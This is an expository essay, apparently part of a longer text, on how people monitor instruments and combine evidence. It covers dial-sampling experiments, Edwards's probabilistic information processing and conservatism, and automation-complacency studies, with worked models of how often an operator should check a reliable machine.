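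The position of the dials mattered too. In the 2018 experiment, the uncorrected slope was 1.00 when the two fastest dials were in the middle of the panel, but 0.44 in the layout that required the most eye movement. People may therefore neglect a dial because it is far from the others they are watching, even if they know how fast it moves. A designer can correct that by moving the dial, without training the person watching it.

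The same experiment shows why the 2W rule is a poor standard for catching brief events. People looked at the slowest dial about once every five seconds, more than three times as often as the rule requires. Even so, they caught only 31% of its crossings, compared with at least 47% on each of the other dials. A press counted only if it came within half a second of a crossing, and someone who looks every five seconds will usually be looking elsewhere when a crossing happens. Judged by the misses, people watched this dial too little, even though they exceeded the 2W rule.

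### What a look is worth

Eisma and colleagues recount that in 1966 Carbonell proposed a rule that, unlike those so far, accounts for the risk of postponing a look at the other instruments. Each postponed instrument carries a risk equal to the probability that it goes over its limit multiplied by the severity of the consequences if it does. The monitor should look at the instrument with the highest risk, so a slow dial on a reactor may deserve more looks than a fast dial on a coffee machine.

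Sheridan (1970), in *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample*, asked how long a supervisor should wait between looks at a process to get the highest overall payoff. The supervisor resets the controls after each look, using the best information available. Sheridan used preposterior analysis, a method for working out the value of a look before taking it. The supervisor considers everything the look might show and what they would do in each case, then averages the benefit over those possibilities.

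To illustrate with a simplified example and made-up costs, suppose the supervisor sets the controls to follow the best forecast, and the loss at any moment is proportional to the squared error of that forecast. The autocorrelation again decays exponentially. Let one unit of cost be the loss that would build up in one time constant if the supervisor never looked. Just after a look there is no loss, but the forecast soon gets worse, so a single look saves at most half a unit in total.

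If a look costs 0.1 units, the best interval between looks is 0.41 time constants. At 0.3 units, the best interval is about one time constant. At 0.5 units or more, the supervisor does best never to look.

In practice, people may look too often. Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly varying signal and let them choose how far ahead to predict. The participants tended to avoid long intervals even when the best strategy called for one, much as Senders's students were unwilling to leave a slow dial unchecked. Sheridan and Rouse also worked out what each person would have had to believe about the task for their choices to be nearly optimal. The difference between those beliefs and the true values gives a measure of how far off the person's estimates are, although the person never states a probability.

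Kvålseth proposed another model of visual sampling in 1978. Neither his model nor Sheridan's had been tested with eye-tracking equipment by 2018, according to Eisma and colleagues.

### The dial that failed

The most interesting result of the experiment came from the student whose recording went wrong in 1964. After filming her, the researchers discovered that the fastest dial had received no signal during the recording. It had been the busiest dial on the panel during ten hours of practice, but its pointer did not move while she was being filmed. She looked at it 20 times in the first minute, then 12, 9, 5, 6, 2, 3, 1, 1 and 0 times in the next nine minutes.

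The three students with a working dial looked at it about 30 times a minute, by the same uncorrected count. The student whose dial did not move divided the time she saved fairly evenly among the other five dials. Senders and colleagues compared the decline in her looks at the unmoving dial to extinction, the psychologists' term for the gradual disappearance of a response that is no longer rewarded. They thought she had kept expecting something to happen on the dial until ten minutes without movement ended that expectation.

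This looks mostly like correct learning. A pointer that does not move cannot cross a limit, and under the 2W rule a signal with zero bandwidth needs no looks. If anything, she learned slowly, looking at the dial 41 times in the first three minutes. A working pointer on that dial would hardly ever have stood still through several looks in a row, so an ideal forecaster would have realised within seconds that something had changed. Some of her looks, though, may have been sensible checks on whether the signal had come back.

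Whether it was also overreliance depends on why the pointer had stopped. In a chemical plant, a pressure dial might stop moving because someone has shut down the pump, and then there is nothing to watch. But it might also stop because a wire has come loose, and the pressure could be rising dangerously while the pointer rests at zero. Looking at the dial more often would not help, because every look would give the same reassuring reading. Under the forecasting rule, with limits on both sides, a reading of zero justifies the longest wait. The operator would need to recognise that a pointer which never moves is a warning, report the fault and find out the pressure some other way. The student had no other source of information, and her instructions covered only pointers that went over the limit, so her eye movements cannot show whether she would have done this.

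Her belief that nothing would happen on the dial had come from looking at it, so once she stopped looking, she had no new readings to correct that belief. If the signal had returned in the tenth minute, her belief would have become false even though she had done nothing differently. She lost more information than a monitor in a vigilance task who expects few signals, because that monitor still faces the display and may notice a strong one.

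She might still have noticed a signal returning on her panel, since the 2023 experiment suggests that people notice fast pointers they are not looking at. A monitor would not have this help if the reading were a number on another screen or on a page that someone has to open.

Checking once a minute would have taken her about 0.4 seconds, less than 1% of her time, and she had roughly one look per second to spare with the fastest dial out of action. On average, she would have discovered a returning signal after about half a minute. Whether that is soon enough depends on how likely the signal is to return and how much harm a missed crossing could do in the meantime, and a researcher would need to settle both before calling her complacent.

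Her last looks do not even prove that she had stopped checking the dial. Someone who checks at random moments, once a minute on average, will make no check in more than a third of minutes, so a single minute without a look cannot distinguish occasional checking from none. The recording ended there, and she was the only participant whose dial failed.

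## People supply the likelihoods, the computer does the sum: Edwards's warning-system experiments

The student whose fastest dial had stopped had to form one opinion from dozens of looks, none of them conclusive alone. Much monitoring requires the same kind of judgment. A slightly high temperature, an odd noise and a sluggish valve may each be harmless, but together they can make a fault likely. In the 1960s, psychologists at the University of Michigan found that people often conclude too little from such evidence. Ward Edwards, who led the work, wanted to redesign the operator's job so that this weakness did less damage.

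The United States Air Force paid for the research with attack-warning systems in mind. Edwards (1965), in *Human Processing of Equivocal Information*, complained that such systems used very sophisticated methods to gather and display information but then processed it as Alexander the Great had, by showing it to the commander and letting him decide. In 1962 he had proposed that operators take each incoming report separately and judge only how strongly it favoured one hypothesis over another. A computer would then combine their judgments. He called this a probabilistic information processing system, or PIP.

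### Bayes' theorem in odds form

The computer's part of the job is multiplication. For two hypotheses, such as "leak" and "no leak", Bayes' theorem can be written as

**odds after the report = likelihood ratio × odds before the report**

The likelihood ratio again compares the probability of the evidence, here a report, with and without a leak. The first odds come from the base rate, and each result becomes the starting point for the next calculation. If the odds of a leak start at 1 to 100 and three reports have ratios of 10, 4 and 5, the odds rise to 200 to 100, or 2 to 1.

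A report with a likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the calculation filters out irrelevant information. Weak reports can still have a large combined effect. Kaplan and Newman (1963), in *A Study in Probabilistic Information Processing (PIP)*, calculated that forty reports with a ratio of only 1.05 each would raise the probability of the correct hypothesis to 0.80.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the reports are independent under each hypothesis. Edwards (1966), in *Nonconservative Probabilistic Information Processing Systems*, gives the example of an army that cancels all leave while its government recalls its diplomats. The two events tend to happen together, but only because both are preparations for war, so each counts in full. If two pressure gauges share a sensor, however, a fault in the sensor will make both wrong. The second gauge adds almost nothing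 to the first, so its ratio should be close to 1.

Edwards's group first planned to ask operators for the two probabilities in each ratio separately. Six of the experimenters tried this on 777 invented intelligence reports and found it impossible. One report described a diplomatic reception where there was a cake decorated with a flag and candied flowers. If the report had specified candied edelweiss, it would have been less probable under every hypothesis, although the type of flower has no bearing on whether war is coming. Such details cancel out when one probability is divided by the other, so the group asked for the ratios instead.

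### Conservatism

The simplest experiments used poker chips. Suppose an experimenter picks one of two bags at random. One bag has 70% red chips and 30% blue, and the other has the reverse. The experimenter draws twelve chips, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets 8 red and 4 blue. Each red chip multiplies the odds that the bag is mostly red by 70/30, or 2.33, and each blue chip divides them by the same number. The four blue chips cancel four red ones, and the other four red chips give odds of 2.33⁴, or about 30 to 1. The probability that the bag is mostly red is therefore about 0.97.

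Most people give a much lower figure. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, asked twelve people to state their odds on a logarithmic scale. With 70–30 bags, they answered on average as if they had raised the correct ratio to the power 0.52, which would turn 30 to 1 into about 6 to 1, a probability of 0.85. People who answered in probabilities were further off. When one colour was ahead by 25 chips, some answered between 0.80 and 0.90, although the correct probability was above 0.9999.

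Edwards's group called this conservatism. A conservative judge changes their opinion in the right direction, but by less than the evidence justifies. The term does not mean caution about risk. A conservative plant operator would be slow to conclude from several small signs that something was wrong, and so would miss faults. The same operator would also be slow to conclude from a long run of correct readings that a machine was reliable, and so would check it more than necessary.

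The group had first seen conservatism in a harder task with four hypotheses, where a display showed people all the probabilities they needed. When the correct answer was 0.95, people answered between 0.50 and 0.75. Letting people choose their own likelihoods did not remove the effect, and paying them for accuracy reduced it only somewhat. But Edwards also found that people usually changed their opinions too much when the evidence was nearly worthless. An operator who sees mostly meaningless readings might therefore overreact to small fluctuations and still underreact to a strong sign of trouble.

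### A first test with simulated bombs

Kaplan and Newman, at the System Development Corporation in California, tested Edwards's proposal on 18 students. The students imagined that an enemy was aiming all its bombs at one kind of target, either military, industrial or civilian. They had to work out which kind from booklets of 40 maps, each showing where one bomb had landed.

In half of the sessions, the students estimated the probability of each strategy directly and revised it from map to map. In the other half, they judged how likely the bomb was to land where it did under each strategy, and a computer combined these judgments using Bayes' theorem. In eight of the nine versions of the task, the computer gave the correct strategy a higher probability than the students' direct estimates did, and its probabilities approached their final level sooner. Less accurate bombing made the direct estimates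 worse but had no clear effect on the computer's results.

This was an easy test for the computer. The early bombs favoured the correct strategy by 60 to 1 or more, so a perfect calculation reached its maximum of 0.98 within two to four maps. Even with poor judgments, the computer would have done well if they usually favoured the right strategy. The scoring also worked against the direct estimates. Kaplan and Newman told the students that their three probabilities need not add up to one, then rescaled them so that they did. If a student wrote 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the rescaling would have reduced the 0.7 to 0.58. Some students also said they were "quite sure" of the answer but wrote down only 0.6 or 0.7.

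In a more complicated version later that year, the computer-combined judgments were slightly worse than the direct ones. The students seem to have simplified the task in a way the experimenters had not expected.

### The Michigan simulation

Edwards's group ran a much larger test, described in the 1966 report and in *Probabilistic information processing systems* (Edwards, Phillips and colleagues, 1968). They invented a world set in 1975, with a 50-page history, and asked students to act as duty operators in the basement of the Pentagon. The operators had to consider six hypotheses: four particular wars, "some other major conflict", and continued peace.

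The group recruited 75 male students, taught them about this world for around ten hours and gave them a difficult exam. It kept the 36 highest scorers, of whom 34 finished the experiment. Each operator worked alone through 18 scenarios of 60 reports. The reports came from a missile-warning radar, spy satellites and an intelligence service, and almost all of them meant little. According to one, Soviet paratroop units had probably grown by 20%, judging from the output of parachute factories and boot shops.

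The experiment compared four systems. In the proposed system, the operator gave five likelihood ratios for each report, comparing each kind of war with peace, and never saw the accumulated result. In the other three, operators combined the reports in their heads. One group revised the odds of each war, another revised the probabilities, and the last named a fair price for insurance that would pay out if a particular war began. Edwards meant the insurance task to resemble existing practice, in which a commander looks at the information and decides what to do. All four systems began each scenario with odds of 5 to 1 in favour of peace over each war.

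The groups largely agreed on which wars the evidence favoured, but differed greatly in how much it changed their odds. The third column of the table shows how much the odds changed in each system when the same evidence changed the proposed system's odds by a factor of 100. These figures come from the slopes Edwards reported.

| What the operator gave | Operators | Change in odds when the proposed system's changed 100-fold | Odds of war when the proposed system's were 99 to 1 |
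|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratios, combined by computer | 8 | 100-fold | 99 to 1 |
| Revised odds | 10 | 7-fold | 4.0 to 1 |
| Revised probabilities | 6 | 6-fold | 4.6 to 1 |
| Insurance prices | 10 | 3.5-fold | 1.9 to 1 |

(The group that gave odds leaned more towards peace than the group that gave probabilities, which is why it has the lower figure in the last column despite reacting slightly more to the evidence.)

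Edwards concluded that the proposed system was at least twice as efficient as the next best one. The experimenters had hoped for an improvement of 10% or 20%. On the logarithmic scale he used, the same evidence moved the system's estimates about 2.4 times as far as those of the group that revised odds, and 3.7 times as far as those of the group that set insurance prices.

A system that moves the odds further is better only if the evidence justifies the movement, and because the experiment's world was invented, nobody could say what the correct odds were. Edwards knew this, and argued that agreement with the eventual outcome would also be a misleading test. Suppose an experimenter has picked the mostly red bag from the earlier example but by chance draws five blue chips and one red. The correct probability that the bag is mostly red is then 0.03. Someone who says 0.45 is closer to the truth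 than someone who says 0.05, since the bag is in fact mostly red, but has made worse use of the evidence.

Edwards instead favoured the system that needed the least evidence to reach the conclusion all the systems eventually reached, provided that it could reverse that conclusion as easily as the others if later evidence pointed the other way. A system that exaggerated every report could also do well on this measure. The result shows that probabilities change more when people judge reports one at a time, but it does not show that the final probabilities are accurate.

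A smaller experiment by Lawrence Phillips in the same report did have correct answers, because a computer had counted the two-letter combinations being judged. Six editors of the student newspaper judged whether these combinations came from the beginnings or the ends of words in their own editorials. When the letters came from the beginnings of words, the editors' own running odds were only about a twentieth of the correct ones. The editors also tended to favour beginnings, and when the computer multiplied their separate likelihood ratios, it multiplied this bias too. A bias of 1.2 in each of ten ratios, for instance, becomes a factor of about 6. After Phillips corrected for the bias, the computer's odds lay between the editors' own and the correct ones.

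The proposed system also depends on its list of hypotheses, because a computer that only multiplies ratios cannot add new ones. If a plant develops a fault that is not on the list, the system will spread the probability among the listed faults. A catch-all hypothesis such as "some other major conflict" helps, but its likelihood ratio is hard to judge because it depends on which other conflicts are plausible at the time.

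### Should the estimator see the system's opinion?

In his diagram of a PIP, Edwards put a question mark on the arrow running from the display of the system's current odds back to the people estimating the ratios. Operators want to know what effect their judgments have, and it would be hard to hide this from them in a working system. But an operator needs only the new report and the list of hypotheses to estimate a ratio, and knowing the current odds might tempt the operator to aim for a result instead of judging the report.

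Seeing the running odds could lead operators to distort the total in either direction. Suppose four reports in a row each deserve a ratio of 3, which should take the odds from 1 to 1 up to 81 to 1. An operator who feels that 10 to 1 is high enough might enter 3, 3, 1.1 and 1 to keep the display there. The computer would then give the last two reports almost no weight. Another operator might see odds of 9 to 1, read the next report as stronger support for the favored hypothesis because of them, and enter 6 instead of 3. This would count the earlier evidence twice, and the inflated odds could influence the next judgment. Edwards warned that such a loop might make the system unstable.

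To find out, his group brought back 11 of the 34 operators and had all of them estimate likelihood ratios. Six saw the system's current probabilities change on the screen as they moved their levers. The other five saw only what the current report would imply by itself. Both groups worked through nine scenarios, most of which the researchers had rewritten to make the evidence stronger.

Operators who saw the system's opinion moved the odds less than those who didn't. Evidence that changed the odds by a factor of 100 in the group that couldn't see it changed them by a factor of only about 20 in the group that could. That result fell between those of the proposed system and the operators who had revised odds in their heads. We would expect this if some operators were using the levers to set the display to a figure they found reasonable. Edwards concluded that designers should hide the system's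 opinion from the people who estimate the ratios, but admitted that this might be hard to enforce.

The evidence is weak because only 11 people took part and the groups were not well matched. Three of the six who saw the system's opinion had spent the first experiment revising odds, the habit the display was suspected of encouraging. Only one of the five who did not see it had done so. The three gave a total of six ratios above 2 to 1 in 8,100 judgments, while the one in the other group gave 31 in 2,700. This suggests that the display did matter, but the second figure comes from only one person.

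One operator who saw the system's opinion was an exception, giving 145 ratios above 2 to 1, far more than anyone else. He was also erratic, with judgments in a practice scenario that had almost no relation to those he had made in the same scenario during the first experiment. Without him, the difference between the groups would have been larger.

Operators can still see earlier reports when the system's opinion is hidden, and they may need those reports to recognise that a new one repeats an old one and deserves a ratio close to 1. The person who decides what to do needs the combined odds, because the decision depends on them and on the stakes. In Edwards's design this was a separate person, the commander, who could also overrule the system if its opinion was absurd. When one person does both jobs, recording what the dials suggest before looking at an automatic diagnosis provides a second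 piece of evidence, whereas a judgment made after looking may mostly repeat the diagnosis.

### Why people fall short

Psychologists disagreed about the cause of conservatism. One explanation was that people underestimate the strength of the evidence in each report. Another was that they judge each report correctly but combine the reports badly. Du Charme (1969), in *A Response Bias Explanation of Conservative Human Inference*, proposed that people judge and combine reports well enough but avoid giving extreme answers.

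Which explanation is right affects whether Edwards's system is a good remedy. If people combine reports badly, the computer removes the problem. If they underestimate each report, the computer multiplies the underestimates, and the operators need training instead. If they avoid extreme answers, the system still helps, because a single report rarely calls for an extreme ratio. In the Michigan simulation, operators of the proposed system gave a ratio above 2.5 to 1 in only about 1% of their judgments.

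Du Charme asked 26 male students to judge from a series of heights whether an experimenter was sampling men or women. By his figures, a height of 68.2 inches is about seven times as likely for a man as for a woman, and two such heights give odds of about 48 to 1. The students' odds were nearly correct up to about 10 to 1 and too low beyond that. They were too low even when a single height justified odds above 10 to 1 and the students only had to combine it with even starting odds.

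The students seemed reluctant to move the odds by more than about a factor of ten from where they started. When Du Charme told them that the odds were already 10 to 1 before they saw any heights, they did well revising them up to about 100 to 1. When they started at 100 to 1, they did well almost up to 1,000 to 1, so they were not simply avoiding large numbers. An operator who begins a shift believing that a fault is very unlikely could have the same difficulty, since the evidence may have to move the odds by a factor of several hundred before the operator should act.

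Some of the evidence doesn't fit this explanation. Phillips and Edwards found that conservatism stayed constant as more chips came out of the bag, whereas by Du Charme's account it should be absent at first and then grow. Phillips's newspaper editors misjudged individual letter pairs, which is unlikely to be mainly because they avoided extremes, and did even worse when they had to combine them. Probably all three causes contribute, in proportions that depend on the task. Two of them are reasons to let the computer combine the judgments. Du Charme lists several other experiments in which this gave better results than people's own combinations, in tasks ranging from military intelligence to medical diagnosis.

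### Laboratory chips and real forecasts

Conservatism may also be partly a product of the laboratory. Winkler and Murphy, in *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, point out that draws from a bag are independent, while evidence in ordinary life is often redundant. Two witnesses may have spoken to each other, and two instruments may share a power supply. People used to this will treat a fifth red chip as partly a repetition of the first four, which is a sensible habit in a control room but a mistake with poker chips. People may also suspect that the contents of the bag change over time, as the state of a real process does, or that the reports are unreliable.

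Some results support this view. Du Charme and Peterson found only about half as much conservatism with the heights of men and women as in experiments with poker chips, even though the mathematics for heights is more complicated. They suggested that people did better because heights were familiar. Another experiment seemed to refute the idea that people expect the bag to change, but Winkler and Murphy objected that this experiment was artificial too.

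Weather forecasters are the best-known contrasting case. In 1977 Murphy and Winkler reported that American forecasters' probabilities of rain were well calibrated. If the forecasters had been as conservative as the people in the poker-chip experiments, they might have said 85% when the evidence justified 97%, and it would have rained on far more than 85% of those days.

Good calibration shows that experienced people can state probabilities that match how often the events occur, without a computer to combine the evidence for them. It does not prove that the forecasters used all the available evidence.

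Practice in expressing uncertainty as a number seems to matter. Winkler and Murphy compare two forecasters with similar training, one who says only "rain" or "no rain" and one who issues probabilities to the public. Only the second has had this practice. *Expert Opinion About Uncertainty* (Heinrich, 1971), a review of probability judgments in military work, weather forecasting and medicine, separates two skills that such practice could improve. One is stating a number that matches what one believes, and the other is holding beliefs that match reality. Kaplan and Newman's students who felt quite sure but wrote 0.6 may have lacked only the first skill.

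Weather forecasters find out within a day or so whether it rained, and they make enough forecasts to see a pattern in their errors. Operators of an attack-warning system almost never find out whether a likelihood ratio was right, so Edwards was designing for people who could not learn from their errors as forecasters do. Plant operators are somewhere in between. If they wrote down the probability of a fault before each inspection, the plant could compare their estimates with what the inspections found. But this would test only the cases where someone decided to inspect, so it would leave out faults that nobody suspected.

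## When a reliable machine fails: the complacency experiments of 1993

People have little reason to suspect a fault in a machine that nearly always works, so they are unlikely to check for one. As automatic equipment took over more of the work of flying aircraft, crews sometimes didn't notice when it went wrong, and investigators called them complacent.

### A word from incident reports

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects incident reports from pilots and controllers, used complacency as a category. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) quotes the definition from the system's 1976 coding manual: self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". It is hard to judge afterwards whether the assumption was unjustified, because an investigator knows that the equipment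 failed. The crew had to decide how far to trust it before the failure, when it had perhaps worked on every earlier flight.

In 1981 the psychologist Earl Wiener asked an air-safety seminar whether "complacency" was a useful term at all, and called for experiments. *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes a definition from Wiener's paper in which experience, training and knowledge cause complacency. This makes the term sound paradoxical, because those same things should prevent accidents.

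The dispute has continued. *Complacency*, an entry in the online aviation-safety encyclopedia SKYbrary, reports the criticism that the word gives an illusion of understanding and that it replaces one large, vague term with another instead of breaking the behaviour into smaller parts. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones suggested in 2012 that investigators should ask whether people failed to see a risk, or saw it and accepted it. In signal detection terms, failing to see the risk is a wrong probability, and accepting it is a judgment about the stakes.

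A British railway case that Aerossurance describes shows why the distinction helps. In May 2015 a team of track workers near Doncaster walked back from their work site while trains were running, and nothing happened. They assumed they could safely do the same after lunch, and had a near miss. The whole team later agreed that complacency had played a part. One can also describe their mistake as a bad inference. Suppose one such walk in a hundred ends in a near miss. A safe walk happens 99% of the time on that line and 100% of the time on a harmless one, so the likelihood ratio is almost 1, and the uneventful walk should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of the danger.

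### The flight simulation

The first experiments of the kind Wiener wanted came twelve years after he asked for them. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Everyone in the main experiment had three tasks. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to hold the fuel in two main tanks at a set level, and monitored four temperature and pressure gauges, though software did most of the monitoring.

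The 1992 report describes what appears to be this main experiment, with 24 adults, in more detail. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, the pointer of one gauge moved away from the middle of its scale. Usually the software detected the fault, switched on a red light and corrected the pointer within four seconds. When the software missed a fault, a green "OK" light stayed on, and participants could notice the fault only by looking at the pointer. They had ten seconds to press the right key before the fault disappeared by itself.

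For the constant group, the software's reliability stayed the same throughout. It caught 14 of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block (87.5%) for half of this group and nine (56.25%) for the other half. For the variable group, the software switched between these two levels every ten minutes. The experimenters told all participants that the software was not completely reliable and that they had to catch any faults it missed.

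Parasuraman and colleagues expected the constant group to do worse because of what the psychologist Ellen Langer called premature cognitive commitment. A person forms an opinion of a device when they first encounter it, and that opinion becomes fixed if the device behaves the same way every time afterward. The researchers expected software whose performance kept changing to leave people more open-minded.

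The results fitted this prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes. According to the 1993 article, they began to differ at about 20 minutes, although in the 1992 figures the difference is already significant in the second ten-minute block. After the fourth block, the variable group caught more than 80% of the faults that the software had missed, while the constant group's detection rate stayed low. For the last 20 minutes of the final session, the experimenters switched the software off to simulate a complete breakdown. The constant group then improved but did not match the variable group.

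In the second experiment, people had only the gauges to watch. They detected the software's failures very efficiently, and the pattern of its reliability made no difference. Poor eyesight, unclear gauges or boredom therefore cannot explain the misses in the main experiment, where people also had something else to do.

Real equipment fails far less often than twice in ten minutes. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman gave people just one failure in a half-hour session, either early or late. People who also had to track the target and manage the fuel noticed the failure less often than people who only watched the gauges. They were also less likely to notice it when it came late.

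### Had the constant group misjudged the software?

The constant group's results do not fit the explanation suggested by the vigilance experiments, that people miss signals because they have met few and come to expect few. People in the constant group with the worse software had seven faults to catch in each block, while the variable group averaged four and a half. Yet they did no better than the people in the constant group who had only two. If the groups were equal in size, this comparison involved about six people on each side, so a moderate difference could easily have gone undetected, but one as large as the gap between the constant and variable groups is unlikely to have.

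The constant group neglected the gauges but tracked the target and managed the fuel no better than the variable group, as far as an experiment with 24 people can show. It seems that people in the constant group could have watched the gauges more closely without doing much worse at their other tasks.

The software missed seven faults in 16, so an accurate estimate of its reliability can hardly have reassured people. They probably never formed one, because they got no feedback when they missed a fault. Someone who missed all seven would have seen nine red lights, each followed by a correction, and a green light the rest of the time, so the software would have looked perfect. The student who stopped looking at an unmoving dial lost evidence in the same way. The variable group got no better feedback on its misses, but the number of red lights and of faults left for people to catch changed every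 ten minutes, which may have kept them from settling on an opinion.

The participants' behaviour in the final 20 minutes is the hardest to defend as sensible. With the better software, a red light had come on about every 43 seconds. If faults arrive at random at that rate, the chance of a given five minutes passing without a red light is less than one in a thousand. With the worse software, it is about one in 90. Anyone keeping even a rough count would have realised within minutes that the software had stopped. Both groups had the necessary skill, because they had detected faults well in practice, when they did the whole job by hand.

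These results can be explained without assuming that anyone felt self-satisfied. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) presents a connectionist computer simulation, which is a network of simple linked units. The model accounts for the basic complacency effect, the effect of variable reliability, and the recovery in people's monitoring when they get control back from time to time.

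That recovery suggests a remedy, which Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*. They gave people manual control of the gauges for ten minutes in the middle of the experiment. In one group everyone got control, and in another only those who had been missing too many failures did. When the software took over again, both groups caught more of its failures than before. They had dealt with every fault themselves for ten minutes, which may have reminded them how often faults occurred.

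### What an optimal monitor would do

In 2000 Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the whole approach, arguing that a missed failure does not prove complacency unless the person looked less often than an optimal monitor would have. Otherwise, calling operators complacent merely blames them, when "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design" (quoted by Aerossurance). Moray later called a monitor who looks exactly as often as they should "eutactic", one who looks too rarely "complacent" and one who looks too often "sceptical".

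In the flight simulation, a fault lasted ten seconds, so someone who checked the gauges every 20 seconds would catch at most half of the faults the software missed. To catch them all, they would have to look six times a minute. At that rate, only one look in 30 would find anything if the software missed two faults in each block, and about one in nine if it missed seven. Whether looking that often is worthwhile depends on how much a caught fault is worth compared with a moment's attention to the joystick. The experimenters apparently never put a value on either. They asked people to focus on tracking and fuel, and also to supervise the software.

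With such short faults, the best policy is to look either six times a minute or not at all. Up to that rate, each extra look catches the same number of faults on average, so if one look is worth making, all of them are. Reliability therefore affects the best policy only if it changes whether looking is worthwhile. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* describes a more detailed model of a flight simulation with one automated task, in which the best strategy was also the same regardless of reliability.

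When the researchers applied that model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had divided their attention less efficiently than others. But these people became more efficient over time, and the researchers concluded that complacency did not explain their poor monitoring. The improvement is good evidence against a false sense of security that grows with time. It does not prove that these people looked often enough, since their monitoring was still less efficient overall.

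Most real failures last until somebody notices them, and then the best interval between looks does depend on reliability. A simple model shows how. Suppose that each look costs q, that failures arrive at a rate of r per minute, and that an unnoticed failure costs c per minute. A monitor who looks every T minutes pays q/T per minute for looking. A failure can start at any point between two looks, so on average it goes unnoticed for T/2 minutes, and unnoticed failures cost rcT/2 per minute. Longer intervals reduce the first cost and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which happens at

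**T = √(2q ÷ rc)**

In the model, failures are rare enough that two hardly ever occur between consecutive looks. The following table uses made-up penalties of 1 unit for each look and 50 units for each minute a failure goes unnoticed.

| Average time between failures | Best interval between looks | Average time a failure goes unnoticed | Looks per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 2 minutes | 1 minute | 50 |
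| 1,000 minutes | 6.3 minutes | 3.2 minutes | 158 |
| 10,000 minutes | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 500 |

If a machine fails one-hundredth as often, the operator should therefore check it one-tenth as often. Its failures will then go unnoticed for ten times as long, even though the operator has done everything right. An investigator who sees only that the operator took ten minutes to notice a failure cannot tell whether the operator was complacent or was following the best policy for a very reliable machine. The last column shows why the job becomes so unrewarding as machines get more reliable. The operator makes more checks for each failure found, even though the checks are further apart.

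A fairly rough estimate of how often the machine fails is good enough. Someone who thinks it fails a quarter as often as it does will look half as often as they should, which raises the total loss by only 25%. Someone who underestimates the failure rate by a factor of a hundred will look a tenth as often as they should, and the total loss will be about five times the minimum.

The formula also fits the second experiment of 1993. With only the gauges to watch, a look has almost no downside, so the best interval between looks is close to zero. But the formula cannot explain the difference between the constant and variable groups in the main experiment, because a look had the same downside for both groups and the variable group's average failure rate lay between those of the two halves of the constant group.

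Some failures cause harm too quickly for this kind of spot check. *Valley of Dangerous Complacency*, a page on the website Arbital, describes a robotic car that makes the right decision 99% of the time. Its driver has to grab the wheel daily and so stays alert. If the car is right 99.99% of the time, the driver has to step in to prevent a crash on only one day in a hundred, and watching the car feels pointless. At 100%, the driver could safely relax. A failure that can kill within seconds has an enormous c in the formula, so even with very reliable software, the best interval between checks may be too short for anyone to keep up for hours. Such a car needs either to give the driver more warning or to be reliable enough to do without a human monitor.

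### Counting the checks

Moray and Inagaki's objection made it necessary to measure how often people check as well as what they miss. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey did this in Berlin in 2008 with 24 engineering students, one of whom they had to exclude. The students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, which controlled oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, temperature and pressure. When a fault occurred, an automatic aid raised an alarm, named the cause and proposed a series of actions. Tank levels, gas flows and graphs appeared for ten seconds only when a student clicked on them, so the record of clicks showed exactly what each student had checked. Two side tasks, noting a reading once a minute and reacting to a symbol on the screen, competed for attention.

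All the students learned in training that the aid could fail. For half of them, it missed two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenters made sure they knew about the misses. For the others, it caught all ten. The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid handled the first nine correctly but raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth.

Students who had experienced misses made about 19 checks a minute in the quiet minutes before a fault, compared with 14 for those who had only been warned. When the aid missed its first fault, 80% of the warned students failed to react before the system reached an extreme state, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses. The groups were small (about eight students in ten failed in the first and two in eleven in the second), but the difference is too large to attribute to chance. It had almost disappeared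 by the second miss, when 22% failed in one group and 18% in the other. The warned students had apparently learned from a single miss during the work what the others had learned in training.

The warned students may not have been careless, because they had seen different evidence. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate a rate from a few cases, adds one to the number of misses and two to the number of faults before dividing. After training, it gives a miss rate of 3 in 12 for students who had seen two misses and 1 in 12 for those who had seen none. By the square-root formula, the first group should then check about 1.7 times as often as the second. They checked about 1.3 times as often, which was an adjustment in the right direction but smaller than the formula suggests. The second group was also relying on a record that, by chance, made the aid look more reliable than it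 was.

Bahner and colleagues measured how thoroughly students checked the aid's diagnoses against a fixed standard, following Moray and Inagaki, because comparing two groups cannot show whether either one checked enough. They listed the readings a student needed to confirm each diagnosis, and calculated what share of these the student looked at before ordering a repair. The average over the first nine faults was 60%. On the last fault, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. The students who recognised it as wrong had checked 89% of the necessary readings on the earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it.

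This answers much of the objection. The experimenters measured the lack of checking while the aid was still working properly, rather than inferring it from the later mistake. However, their standard requires a complete check every time, whatever the aid's record and however long a check takes. An optimal monitor might sometimes do less. Suppose a full check takes five seconds, a wrong repair wastes one minute, and nothing else is at stake. Then checking saves time on average only when the chance of a wrong diagnosis is above one in twelve. The students had by then seen about 20 correct diagnoses in a row and could reasonably have put the chance lower. On a real spacecraft, with a crew's oxygen at stake, a much smaller chance would justify the five seconds. The students were instructed to cross-check the aid, which suggests that the experimenters had such high stakes in mind.

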